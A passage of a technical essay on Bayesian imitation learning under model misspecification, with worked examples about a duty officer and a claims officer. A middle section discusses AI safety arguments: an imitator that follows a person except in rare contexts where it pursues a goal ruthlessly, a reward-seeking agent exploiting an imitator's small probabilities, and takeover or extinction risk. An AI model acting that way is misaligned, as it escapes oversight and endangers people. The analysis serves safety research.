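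The result also depends on which calls the officer receives. Suppose an answering machine handles half the routine calls. Alarms then make up about one call in 500, and B becomes the closest model, although she treats each kind of call as before. The switch happens when alarms reach about one call in 690.

Economists have studied a version of this in which the learner's own actions change the frequencies. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe people who learn by Bayes' rule from a misspecified model and act on what they believe. If their behaviour settles down, their beliefs put all their weight on the models closest to the truth, as measured by a KL divergence whose weights depend on their actions. In one example, a monopolist assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If the true demand curve bends, the prices the monopolist charges determine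 which part of the curve it sees, and therefore which line fits best.

### Habits carried over from common cases

Model A's mistake is to apply the officer's habit on routine calls to alarms, because it uses one escalation rate for both. Parekh and colleagues calculate the effect for a simple family of models in which the action is a multiple θ of some input, plus bell-shaped noise. If the person uses a different multiple θᵢ for each kind of situation, and that kind makes up a share ρᵢ of the data, the best single multiple is

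θ = ρ₁θ₁ + ρ₂θ₂ + …

A claims officer might pay the full invoice on 95% of claims and a fifth of it on the rest, which come from garages she distrusts. The fitted model predicts a payment of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 96% of the invoice, on every claim. That is close to what she pays on most claims but almost five times what she pays the distrusted garages. In a simulation by Parekh and colleagues, reducing one of three kinds of robot demonstration from 21 to 9, out of 63, significantly lowered the robot's success on that kind.

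The formula assumes that the inputs are about equally large in each kind of situation. If the distrusted garages send invoices ten times the usual size, the best single multiple falls to 33%, and nearly everyone else is now underpaid. The multiple falls because the model assumes the noise has the same spread in pounds on small and large payments, not because the calculation includes the stakes. An error of £1,000 therefore counts equally on both, and a given percentage error counts for more on a large invoice. If the spread were proportional to the invoice, the best multiple would return to 96%.

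The problem disappears if the model has a separate adjustable number for each kind of situation. Each part of the sum can then be minimized separately, so the frequencies no longer matter. For example, suppose the duty officer's alarms have their own escalation rate, with a uniform prior. After ten alarms, all escalated, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will be escalated. Ten alarms take about 10,000 calls to arrive, so the predictor still learns about alarms slowly, but it learns the right rate. However, somebody has to know in advance that alarms are a separate kind of call. The officer may also treat calls from a certain caller, or calls just after a shift change, differently in a way that nobody has thought to record.

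### Two behaviours averaged into a third

A model can also be wrong because it gives a single answer where the person has two. Suppose the claims officer settles disputed £10,000 claims by paying either nothing or the full amount, with equal chance. In thousands of pounds, she picks 0 or 10. The model class contains only bell curves, each with a centre μ and a standard deviation σ. The average log loss of such a curve is

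ln σ + (average of (x − μ)²) / 2σ² + a constant,

and it is smallest when μ and σ match the mean and standard deviation of her payments. Both are 5 here. This curve puts about 16% of its probability between 4 and 6, where she never pays anything, and only 19% within 1 of either amount she does pay. Its highest point is at 5, so an imitator that always made the most probable payment would offer £5,000 on every claim.

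A narrow curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, would describe half of her decisions well. But it gives almost no probability to a payment of 10, so its average loss is 25.9 nats, compared with 3.0 for the wide curve. More generally, Huszár writes that when a model with a single peak is fitted to behaviour with several peaks by minimising KL divergence, it tends to cover all the peaks, even if this puts probability where the true distribution has none. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, treats averaging distinct strategies as a separate error from errors in fitting the recorded actions. For example, if a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, averaging the two paths leads to a collision.

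In the example of the officer with two habits, the mixture missed a real behaviour. Here, every model in the class that fits one behaviour nearly rules out the other, so the closest model predicts a behaviour in between that the person doesn't show.

Huszár argues that, to generate realistic images or text, one should ideally minimise the KL divergence in the opposite direction. So far the average has run over the person's choices. In the reverse direction it runs over the model's choices:

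reverse KL = sum over choices of m(choice) × ln( m(choice) / p(choice) ).

The reverse divergence penalizes a model heavily for often predicting something the person rarely does, and only lightly for leaving out something she does often. If the officer's payments varied slightly around 0 and 10, the best bell curve would be a narrow one around one of the two amounts. Huszár concedes that the reverse divergence isn't practical as a training objective, because computing it requires the true probabilities, and a record contains only samples.

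*Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) objects that computing the reverse divergence from the record instead of the true distribution would force the model to give zero probability to anything not in the record, which effectively prevents it from generalising. The paper defends the usual direction because that direction doesn't let a model drop a behaviour that appears in the data. This is valuable for rare choices, since a model that gave escalation zero probability would have an infinite loss after one escalated call.

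Reversing the direction of the divergence would not help with the duty officer's alarms either. If we reverse it within each situation and keep the frequencies the same, model A scores 0.0030 nats per call and model B scores 0.0080, so A wins by a wider margin than before. The direction affects which errors count as serious within a situation, but alarms still make up only one call in 1,000.

### Acts the person never performs

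In the usual direction, KL divergence penalises a model much more heavily for ruling out something the person does than for allowing something she never does. Suppose a model gives a total probability of ε to acts she never performs and divides the rest among her real choices in the correct proportions. Its KL divergence is −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε when ε is small, so a 1% chance of such acts gives 0.01 nats. If instead she performs an act 1% of the time and the model gives it one chance in a million, the divergence is 0.08 nats, eight times as much. If the model gives that act zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

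This small penalty is then multiplied by how often the situation occurs. Imagine a model that is right about the duty officer on every routine call but gives a 50% chance that she will hang up on an alarm, which she has never done. The other 50% is divided among her actual responses in the proportions she chooses them. The model's KL divergence is 0.69 nats on an alarm but 0.0007 nats per call overall, so it would easily beat both A and B.

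*Boltzmann Encoded Adversarial Machines* (2018) points out that far more models have a small KL divergence in the usual direction than in both directions. So when several models fit a record about equally well, we should expect many of them to assign some probability to things that never happen.

Averaging over models adds more of this stray probability in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a Bayesian imitator based on Solomonoff's mixture over all programs in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They argue that in a new situation it must give meaningful probability to many acts the person would never perform, because it has too little information to rule them out. Their proof starts with any program that models the person and any simple event that has not happened yet. A second program copies the first until the event occurs and then follows some other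 plan. If the second program is longer by Δ bits, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.

Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so data from before it cannot change the ratio of their weights. For example, suppose the duty officer has never received a bomb threat, and describing "hang up on bomb threats" takes ten extra bits. The program with that exception has about a thousandth of the weight of the program it copies, whether the record contains 100 calls or 100 million. More data still helps indirectly, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

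The paper also gives an example of why a small KL divergence does not make an imitator a safe base for another agent. In the example, a trusted person never performs some act, and an imitator performs it with probability ε/2. For small ε, the divergence from the person to the imitator is below ε. A second agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from this agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never does. The paper's main concern is an agent that seeks reward under a rule that keeps it close to the imitator. Because the imitator gives the act some probability, such an agent can perform it far more often than the imitator would.

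### Whether copying a person is a well-defined aim

Some researchers have proposed imitation as a way to make AI systems safe, because an exact copy of a person would do only what the person would do. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, imagines a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. He doesn't think it matters much that the user is never in the machine's position, since the user could supply examples by operating the machine by remote control. His main objection is that a machine usually can't match a person exactly, and it is then unclear what copying the person means.

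Christiano's example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Christiano says that the robot should fail every time under many natural definitions of the best copy. Three of these are maximising the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, minimising the KL divergence between them, and making them as hard as possible to tell apart. We actually want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does.

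He doesn't give the direction of the KL divergence, and the answer depends on it. He is right in the reverse direction, where a robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, and any robot that sometimes stacks slowly has an infinite one. In the direction that applies under Bayes' rule, the robot that always fails also has an infinite divergence, because it assigns no probability to the person's three-second successes.

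To get a finite answer, we can suppose that a small share δ of the robot's stacking attempts do happen to take three seconds. Let f be the share of trials in which the robot deliberately fails. The divergence is then

0.95 × ln( 0.95 / ((1 − f)δ) ) + 0.05 × ln( 0.05 / f ).

δ only adds a constant to the divergence, so it doesn't affect the best f, which is 0.05. The robot should try to stack the blocks in 95% of trials and fail in 5%, as the person does. Its attempts will nearly all be slow successes, which is what Christiano wanted. But even with the best f, the divergence is 13.1 nats when δ is one in a million, so the robot is still a poor copy of the person.

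If δ is exactly zero, every possible robot has an infinite divergence and the measure can't rank them. A Bayesian mixture has the same problem when every model gives probability zero to what the person did, because no model then has any weight left. So Christiano's example doesn't show that KL divergence favours failure in the direction that matters for Bayesian prediction, though it does support his broader conclusion that the result depends on how a system approximates a target it can't reach. The bell curve that leads to a £5,000 payment is another example. Christiano still thinks it's worth trying to repair direct imitation, but as a fallback he suggests maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the machine's actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

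Michael Cohen replies in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post that proposes recording groups of people at a computer and running programs that imitate them. He doesn't see why an approximation to ideal sequence prediction would fail to do what we want. It would minimise the KL divergence from the person to the imitator, which he finds easier to think of as ordinary Bayesian updating. The imitator would learn as many of the person's abilities as it could. He concedes that it could fail as in the block example with too few samples or a bad approximation.

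Cohen's choice of direction avoids the robot that always fails, but his answer depends on the post's assumption that the set of policies "includes the truth". Without that assumption, minimising KL divergence selects model A, and the duty officer's alarms go unanswered even with unlimited data and exact updating.

Cohen also argues that small or moderate errors about a person's values don't seem catastrophic, and that a model of someone as completely indifferent to human life would be extremely inaccurate. Such a model would be far off in situations where lives are at stake, but its average error could still be small if those situations are rare. Model A is only 0.0041 nats per call away from the officer, yet it predicts her responses to alarms as if she hardly cared about them.

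In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a narrower claim, that an advanced imitator of people would very likely not gain total control over humanity and accept human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell apart from a person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

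We can work out how good the imitation has to be for this argument to hold. Let K be the total KL divergence from the person to the imitator over all the choices the imitator will make, and let ε be the chance that it performs, at least once, an act the person never would. Divide all possible records into those with such an act and those without. The person's probabilities for the two groups are 0 and 1, and the imitator's are ε and 1 − ε. Merging outcomes into groups can't increase KL divergence, so −ln(1 − ε) ≤ K, or

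ε ≤ 1 − e^(−K).

If K is 0.01, the chance is below 1%, and Cohen and Hutter's argument is sound for any act the person would never perform, however harmful. The argument is also strong in the realizable case, where the loss bound keeps the mixture's expected total divergence finite even over an endless record. The expected divergence left for future choices must therefore shrink towards zero.

In a misspecified class, the divergence can keep growing by a fixed amount per choice. At model A's rate, K passes 4 nats after 1,000 calls, and the bound on ε is then 98%, which rules out almost nothing. An imitator can also score very well on every individual choice and still do something the person never would. If it gives such an act a one-in-a-million chance at each choice, it has a 63% chance of performing the act at least once in a million choices. This adds only 1 nat to the total log loss,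 far too little to notice among the random variation over a record that long.

Cohen and Hutter also address the worry that a learner might settle on a wrong explanation that is close to the right one. They reply that learning algorithms score an explanation by how well it fits the data, not by how well similar explanations fit, and that an advanced algorithm will probably make a small edit that improves the fit. The duty officer's example supports them when the class contains the edited model. Suppose adding "but escalate 95% of alarms" to model A takes 20 extra bits. The edited model then starts 13.9 nats below A in log prior weight but gains 4.09 nats on A per alarm on average, so it should overtake A after about four alarms. A rare pattern is easy to learn if some model in the class can express it and it appears in the record a few times.

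The same calculation gives no protection in situations missing from the record, because there an edit neither gains nor loses anything. Cohen and Hutter discuss the argument that an imitator might act like a person in most contexts but pursue some goal ruthlessly in a few special ones. They call this a "curiously cumbersome" model of the data. In a Bayesian mixture, a cumbersome model has a low prior weight. An exception that takes 20 bits to describe starts with about a millionth of the weight of the plain model, so an imitator that samples from the mixture would rarely follow it. But an exception that takes only ten bits starts with about a thousandth, and neither exception loses weight relative to the plain model until the special context arises.

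## Checking whether the posterior does worse than its best model

When the choices are independent draws and the list of models is finite, the posterior eventually settles on the KL-closest model, provided there is a single closest one. With an infinite list it may never do so, even if the closest model starts with 99% of the prior weight and every rival is worse by a fixed margin. With a long finite list, the posterior can also take a while to settle on the closest model.

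### One good rule among endless bad ones

Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* proves this for classification, the task of predicting a label such as "pay" or "query" from recorded features. In a version of their construction, a claims officer queries half of all claims. The log holds infinitely many yes-or-no details about each claim, and each detail gives one rule, which predicts "query" if the detail is present and "pay" if it isn't.

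The first detail gives a good rule, which is wrong on a random 20% of claims. Every other detail gives a bad rule, which is wrong on 30% of claims. Every bad rule is right on the 40% of claims that are easy. On the other 60%, the hard claims, each bad rule has an even chance of being right, independently of the others.

Each rule only makes a guess, but Bayesian updating requires probabilities. The standard conversion assumes that each rule is wrong with some probability θ, which is the same for every claim. The good rule with θ = 0.2 is the KL-closest model, with a loss of 0.50 nats per claim. A bad rule has its lowest loss, 0.61 nats per claim, at θ = 0.3.

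After 1,000 claims, about 600 have been hard. Each bad rule has a 1 in 2^600 chance of getting all 600 right, but the list is endless, so one of the first 2^600 or so bad rules has probably made no mistakes. If the prior weight of the kth rule falls about as fast as 1/k, this lucky rule starts 416 nats behind. The good rule loses 500 nats over the 1,000 claims and the lucky rule, with θ close to zero, loses almost none, so apart from some smaller terms the lucky rule finishes 84 nats ahead. It is still wrong on 30% of new claims, so it soon makes a mistake, and another lucky rule from further down the list takes over.

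More data doesn't help, because the 416 and the 500 both grow in proportion to the length of the record. Raising the prior weight on the good rule hardly helps either, since going from 50% to 99% takes less than 5 nats off the lucky rule's lead.

Let μ be the good rule's error rate and H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ), its loss per claim in bits. Grünwald and Langford's proof works for bad rules with any error rate below H(μ)/2. If the good rule is wrong 20% of the time, the posterior can stay on rules that are wrong almost 36% of the time. If the prior weights fall as fast as 1/k², the limit drops to H(μ)/4. For this good rule, that limit is below its own 20% error rate, so the proof no longer applies. It still applies to a good rule that is wrong 5% of the time, where the limit is 7.2%.

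The loss bound limits how often the mixture guesses wrong. When its best guess is wrong, the mixture has given the actual choice a probability of at most 0.5, so its loss is at least one bit. Its total loss can exceed the good rule's by only a small amount, so its long-run share of wrong guesses is at most H(μ). If the good rule is wrong 5% of the time, that limit is 29%.

The record does contain enough information to find the good rule. Grünwald and Langford show that another method finds it, by choosing the rule with the smallest value of

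error rate on the record + √( (ln(1/w) + ln n) / 2n ),

where w is the rule's prior weight and n the number of claims. After 1,000 claims the lucky rule scores 0.46. The good rule, with half the prior weight, scores about 0.26.

This is consistent with the convergence theorems. If the good rule with θ = 0.2 described the officer exactly, the posterior would settle on it given any positive prior weight. The rule doesn't describe her exactly, because the other details together reveal which claims are easy and what she does with them. In a variant of the construction, the good rule makes all its errors on hard claims. No rule can then guess better, and only the assumption of a constant error rate is wrong, but the posterior still doesn't settle on the good rule.

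Theorems for misspecified classes usually require the class to be simple or convex, and this one is neither. Adding every average of its members would let the posterior converge, but Grünwald and Langford warn that the closest average may still make more wrong guesses than the good rule.

In a finite class, the good rule eventually has the best record, but not immediately. With a million equally weighted bad rules, we can expect at least one to have a better record than the good rule for about the first 340 claims. With a billion, we can expect this for about the first 540 claims.

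### Too many easy points

The classification example is artificial. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) look for the same failure in ordinary regression, where a model predicts a number y from an input x. They generate each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is bell-shaped noise centered on zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The correct average of y is therefore zero at every x.

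The candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50. Each assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x, which is false here because half the points have no noise. The KL-closest model is the flat line at zero, with a noise variance half that of the noisy points. It has the simplest form in the class and a substantial prior weight.

As the sample grew, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree. After 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0), the average curve passed through zero at x = 0 but was far from zero at most other inputs. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), the noise assumption held and ordinary Bayes predicted very well. Those points had made its predictions worse even though they lie exactly on the correct line.

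Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments replace the polynomials with 50 independent, normally distributed inputs, of which only four affect y. Averaged over 30 runs, the posterior's squared error over roughly the first 100 points was about three times that of the best model. Its predictions were also overconfident, with larger errors than the posterior implied. The posterior eventually recovered, but recovery took far more data with 100 inputs than with 50. When the noise assumption held, going from 50 inputs to 100 made almost no difference. They conclude that with infinitely many inputs the posterior would probably never recover, though they don't prove it.

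Several standard methods for choosing a model did badly on the same data. AIC, which penalises a model for each extra parameter, performed about as badly as Bayes and recovered less well. So did generalised cross-validation, a shortcut for testing each model on points left out of the fit. Leave-one-out cross-validation often kept choosing models that were too large. BIC, whose penalty grows with the sample, and cross-validation in ten blocks eventually found the right model. With fewer than 150 data points, none of the five came close to SafeBayes, the authors' own remedy, which slows the updating.

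The failure doesn't depend on the easy points being exactly at zero. When they had a little noise, with a variance 25 times smaller than the other points had, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. The problems were also smaller when only a quarter of the points were easy. A prior recommended in the statistical literature prevented the failure when half the points were easy, but when three quarters were easy, the failure returned and was worse than before.

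Grünwald and van Ommen admit that anyone who plotted these data would probably notice the problem, and that further study is needed to find out whether it occurs in real data. A record of a person's decisions could plausibly have the same structure. A claims officer might pay routine invoices to the penny but vary a good deal in how much she pays on disputed ones, while a simple model assumes that she varies equally on both.

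### How the average can beat its members

The loss bound still holds in the regression experiment, so the mixture's log loss can't be much worse than the flat line's. It was much better for about the first 100 points. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss means the mixture could compress the data into fewer bits.

In an invented example, half of the claims an officer handles are routine, and she pays all of these. The rest are disputed, each from a different garage, and she pays 70% of them at random. One model gives "pay" a probability of 0.85 on every claim. Each of the other models is a pattern that labels every garage "pay" or "query". It gives a probability of 0.99 to her following the label on a disputed claim, and the same probability to her paying a routine one. The 85% model gets half the prior weight, and all possible patterns share the other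 half equally.

Each disputed claim removes almost all the weight from the patterns that listed that garage wrongly. The remaining patterns match on past garages but are evenly split on the next one, so their average gives "pay" a probability of 0.5.

| | 85% model | A typical pattern | Average of the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "pay", routine claim | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "pay", new disputed claim | 0.85 | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.50 |
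| Log loss per claim (nats) | 0.423 | 1.159 | 0.352 |
| Wrong guesses on new disputed claims | 30% | 50% | 50% |

The 85% model is the KL-closest single model. A typical pattern is far worse, but the average of the patterns has a lower log loss than the 85% model by 0.071 nats per claim, or about 71 nats over 1,000 claims, with a standard deviation of 18. After 1,000 claims, the KL-closest model has almost none of the posterior weight.

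The average of the patterns does well because it is nearly certain about routine claims and unsure about disputed ones, which no single model in the class can be. Similarly, after 50 points in the regression experiment, the mixture's prediction had a much smaller variance at x = 0 than the flat line's. This improved its predictions of the points at (0, 0) by more than the wrong curves worsened its predictions elsewhere.

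The mixture can't beat every model on the record it has already seen, because its probability for the record is a weighted average of theirs. One pattern matches all the officer's past decisions and loses only 10 nats over the 1,000 claims. But it matches them only by luck, like the bad rule with the perfect record, and it is no better than any other pattern at predicting the next garage.

The example also shows why predictions with a good log loss can still lead to bad decisions. Among single regression models with the same noise variance, the one with the lowest log loss also has the lowest squared error. This needn't hold for an average of several models, which can reduce its log loss by being more uncertain where its errors are larger, even while its central prediction gets worse.

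Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants a low log loss. Whether that applies to an imitator depends on how it turns the mixture into an action. If it chooses at random using the mixture's probabilities, its average KL divergence from the officer is 0.046 nats per claim, compared with 0.117 for the 85% model, so hypercompression makes it a better copy of her overall. However, it still pays only 50% of disputed claims, while she pays 70%.

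An imitator that always takes the more probable action faces a tie on every new disputed claim, so it is wrong half the time, compared with 30% for the 85% model. An imitator that draws one model from the posterior and follows it does even worse, because it loses the benefit of averaging and would also query about half the disputed claims with near certainty. For payment amounts, a natural choice is to pay the mixture's average prediction, but the regression experiment found the large errors in that prediction.

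### Measuring how far the models disagree

Hypercompression should be very rare if the class is right. Suppose model i produced the record x. The average of M(x)/mᵢ(x) over the records it could produce is then at most 1, because the mixture's probabilities add up to 1. Hence

probability that the mixture beats model i by K nats or more ≤ e^(−K).

In one run of the regression experiment, the mixture was ahead of the best model by a margin that should have had probability below e^(−30). But Grünwald and van Ommen knew which model was best because they had generated the data. Nobody knows which model is best for a real person, so we need a check that uses only the record and the posterior.

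A first check is whether the posterior stays spread out as the record grows. This spread matters only if the models make different predictions. Slow convergence alone doesn't prove that the posterior does worse than its best model. Grünwald and van Ommen consider two models of a coin, one that gives heads a probability of 0.2 and one that gives it 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, the 0.2 model still leads after 50 flips in about 10% of records. If the true probability is 0.8, this happens in about 2 of 100,000 records. The posterior settles on the 0.8 model in both cases, but it takes longer when both models are wrong.

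Looking at the posterior only once can also mislead in the other direction, since with a fair coin it usually seems to have settled. A better check adds up the disagreement over the whole record. The mixability gap does this by comparing two losses at each choice:

gap = (average of the models' log losses, using the posterior weights) − (log loss of the mixture).

The gap between the models' average loss and the mixture's loss is never negative, and it is zero when all the models with any weight give the same probability to what happened. In the first example with the three models of a claims officer, the mixture lost 0.357 nats on the first payment and the models lost 0.399 on average, a gap of 0.042 nats.

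For the fair coin with models 0.2 and 0.8, the gap is largest when heads and tails are level. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that heads and tails are level often enough for the total gap to grow with the square root of the number of flips. The total averages about 55 nats after 10,000 flips. If the 0.8 model were correct, the average total would stay below 1 nat, however many flips there were. In the example with the garages, the total grows by about 0.8 nats per claim once the patterns have taken over.

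A theorem in the same paper bounds the gap when the person is in the class. For a countable class, with limits on the prior and on how far the models' probabilities can differ, the expected gap at the nth choice very probably shrinks at least as fast as ln n / n. The total gap then grows very slowly, so a total that keeps rising steadily is strong evidence that the class is wrong. The conditions don't hold for the regression experiment, and Grünwald and van Ommen offer the theorem only as an idealised case.

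They also don't know whether a posterior that stays spread out always leads to hypercompression, although hypercompression requires such a posterior. A large total gap is therefore a reason to check how well the predictor performs at its task, such as choosing the right payment, instead of relying on its log loss.

### Testing whether any model fits

A small gap only shows that the models with any weight agree. In the duty officer's case, the gap falls almost to zero once model A has nearly all the weight, but the imitator still ignores nearly every alarm. We therefore also need an absolute test, which compares a model's predictions with the person's actions rather than with other models' predictions.

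The simplest absolute test compares predicted and actual totals. A model that gives "pay" a probability of 0.9 on each claim predicts about 100 queries in 1,000 claims, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If the officer with the £10,000 rule makes about 50 queries, the prediction is off by more than five standard deviations.

But the posterior may have concentrated on a model that gets the totals right. If the probability of "pay" is adjustable, it settles at 0.95. Under that model, the expected loss is 0.199 nats per claim, which is exactly its actual average loss. Grünwald and van Ommen point out a similar property in regression, where the KL-closest model correctly predicts its own average squared error. A model can therefore pass a test of average performance and still be wrong about every large claim.

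Testing each kind of situation separately reveals the error. If the officer queries five large claims in a row, the model assigns that a probability of 0.05^5, or about 1 in 3 million. But someone has to think of sorting the claims by size, and testing many groupings will make some look suspicious by chance.

Work on robots has applied an absolute test to human input. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, considers a robot that learns what a person wants from demonstrations or from physical corrections. Each hypothesis θ gives every movement a cost, and the robot assumes that the person chooses movements with probability proportional to

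e^(−β × cost).

With β = 0 the person acts at random, and with a large β she nearly always picks the movement that is best under θ. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how careful the person is. Bobu instead uses it to measure how well a hypothesis explains her, and has the robot learn θ and β together. If β is low for every θ, the hypothesis class probably lacks what the person cares about. The test compares each hypothesis with random choice, a standard that doesn't depend on the other hypotheses.

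Bobu and colleagues first tried this on 12 recorded demonstrations of household tasks. In one task, the person wanted the robot's arm to stay close to a table. When the robot's hypotheses included the distance to the table, the demonstrations together gave a high β for the correct hypothesis. Without that distance, β stayed low for every hypothesis, however many demonstrations the robot used.

In a second study, 12 people pushed the robot's arm to correct its movements. The method significantly reduced unintended learning compared with an earlier method that ignored β when the hypotheses couldn't express what people wanted, and did no worse when they could. The robot learned less from corrections it couldn't explain, but Bobu notes that it could also ignore them or stop and ask.

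According to Bobu, the main weakness is that a wrong hypothesis class can sometimes explain the input, so the robot mistakes a missing hypothesis for noise. This becomes more likely as the class grows, because some hypothesis may fit by accident. More varied input reduces the risk.

The claims officer has the same problem. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, querying a claim always gives her 1 less utility than paying it. She pays 95% of claims, so the fitted β is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9, which is fairly confident. If we estimate β from large claims alone, it falls to zero. Fitting a single β to the whole record hides this error, just as averaging the loss does.

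### Small changes to the prior

The checks so far take the models and their prior weights as given. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, ask how far a slight change in the prior could move the posterior's conclusions. With a few discrete outcomes, it moves them little. Suppose a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the coin that always lands heads is 91.0%. Miscounting the bag as 100 coins in total changes this only to 91.2%.

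With continuous outcomes, the choice of prior can move the conclusions across their whole possible range. In one example, the aim is to estimate the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. The prior must agree with given beliefs about the average, the average square and so on, up to some chosen power, but is otherwise free. If the data are measured finely enough, some of the priors that meet these constraints put the estimate close to 0 and others put it close to 1, no matter how many powers are constrained or how many observations there are.

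The construction cuts a tiny gap around the observed value in nearly every model. This hardly changes any model, but those with the gap now give the observation almost no probability, so the few without it dominate the posterior. One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior before seeing the data, to which Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. They also deny that these priors are freakish, saying that such priors are not isolated cases and that their number grows with the amount of data.

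The result gives the range of answers over many possible priors, so it doesn't tell us how wrong a predictor with one prior, fixed in advance, is likely to be. It also doesn't apply to a predictor that only chooses between "pay" and "query", because the number of outcomes is finite. Predicting payment amounts to the penny comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Rounding the amounts to the nearest £100 would lose some detail but avoid the very fine measurements on which the result depends.

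## Choosing how strongly to update: tempered posteriors and SafeBayes

In the example with one good rule and endless bad ones, a lucky rule started 416 nats behind the good rule because of its low prior weight. Its perfect record over 1,000 claims then gained it 500 nats, enough to win. If each claim counted for half as much, the lucky rule would gain only 250 nats and stay well behind. Several researchers have proposed weakening Bayesian updates in this way, and Grünwald and van Ommen do so to fix the failure in their regression experiment.

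### Bayes' rule with a learning rate

The learning rate η is an exponent on the probability that each model gave to the record. After the choices x, the posterior weight of model i is proportional to

wᵢ × mᵢ(x)^η.

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the weights never move from the prior. A rate between 0 and 1 gives a tempered posterior. In log odds,

ln(posterior odds, i to j) = ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) + η × ln( mᵢ(x)/mⱼ(x) ),

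so the evidence shrinks by the factor η while the prior keeps its full strength. After the claims officer's first four decisions, ordinary Bayes gave the steady, coin-toss and repeat models weights of 0.650, 0.279 and 0.071. With η = 0.5 the weights are 0.589, 0.273 and 0.138.

Jewson describes a justification of Bayes' rule that doesn't require any model to be right. The posterior is the set of weights that minimises the models' average total log loss plus the weights' KL divergence from the prior. The learning rate η multiplies the log loss, so when η is smaller, the same move away from the prior requires a larger improvement in fit to the record.

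The loss bound survives, with a larger allowance. At each choice, let vᵢ be the current tempered weights. For η below 1, the mixture's probability v₁m₁ + v₂m₂ + … is at least (v₁m₁^η + v₂m₂^η + …)^(1/η). Multiplying the second expression over all the choices gives (w₁m₁(x)^η + w₂m₂(x)^η + …)^(1/η), which is at least wᵢ^(1/η) × mᵢ(x). Hence

mixture's total log loss ≤ model i's total log loss + ln(1/wᵢ)/η.

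The far-fetched model with a prior weight of one in a million had an allowance of 13.8 nats. With η = 0.5 the allowance doubles to 27.6 nats, which is still very little over 10,000 claims.

### The central condition

A smaller learning rate helps if it stops bad models from winning by luck. The central condition describes how small it has to be. Let m* be the KL-closest model. The condition holds at a rate η if, for every model i in the class,

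average of ( mᵢ(choice) / m*(choice) )^η ≤ 1,

where the average is over the person's true behaviour. If m* is exactly right, the condition holds at η = 1, because the average is then just the sum of model i's probabilities.

We can work out the limit for a coin and two models that give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so the 2/3 model is closest. The ratio of the 1/3 model's probability to the 2/3 model's is 1/2 on heads and 2 on tails, so the average is 0.6 × 2^(−η) + 0.4 × 2^η. This is 1.10 at η = 1 and 0.99 at η = 0.5. More generally, when the share of heads is p, the largest rate that meets the condition is log₂( p/(1 − p) ):

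| Share of heads | Largest η that meets the condition |
|---|---|
| 2/3 (the 2/3 model is right) | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 (the models tie) | none above 0 |

With only two models, ordinary Bayes eventually finds the closer one at any share of heads above 0.5, whether or not the condition holds. The condition matters when there are very many models. To see why, suppose that the choices are independent draws and that for every bad model the average above is at most some number c below 1. The average of (mᵢ(x)/m*(x))^η over whole records of n choices is then at most c^n. The prior weights of the bad models add up to at most 1, so

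average tempered odds of all the bad models together, against m* ≤ c^n / w*,

where w* is the prior weight of the closest model. The right side shrinks to zero however many bad models there are.

If the learning rate is strictly below the largest one that meets the condition, the average is below 1 for each model that differs from m*. An infinite class of models also requires an assumption that keeps these averages from getting arbitrarily close to 1, such as a limit on how far the models' probabilities can differ.

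In the example with the endless bad rules, the good rule is wrong on 20% of claims and each bad rule on 30%. At η = 1, the average is 1.4 for a bad rule that claims to be almost never wrong, so the condition fails. It holds below about η = 0.39. At η = 0.2, every bad rule's average is at most 0.988. If the good rule with θ = 0.2 has half the prior weight, the combined odds of all the bad rules against it average at most about 1 to 150,000 after 1,000 claims. The posterior doesn't necessarily go wrong when the condition fails. At η = 0.5 the condition narrowly fails, but the good rule typically still finishes about 30 nats ahead.

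In a convex class, the condition always holds at η = 1. Mixing a little of any model m into m* gives another member of the class, and no member has a lower average loss than m*. The average loss of (1 − ε)m* + εm changes at a rate of 1 − (average of m/m*) as ε rises from zero. This rate can't be negative, so the average of m/m* is at most 1.

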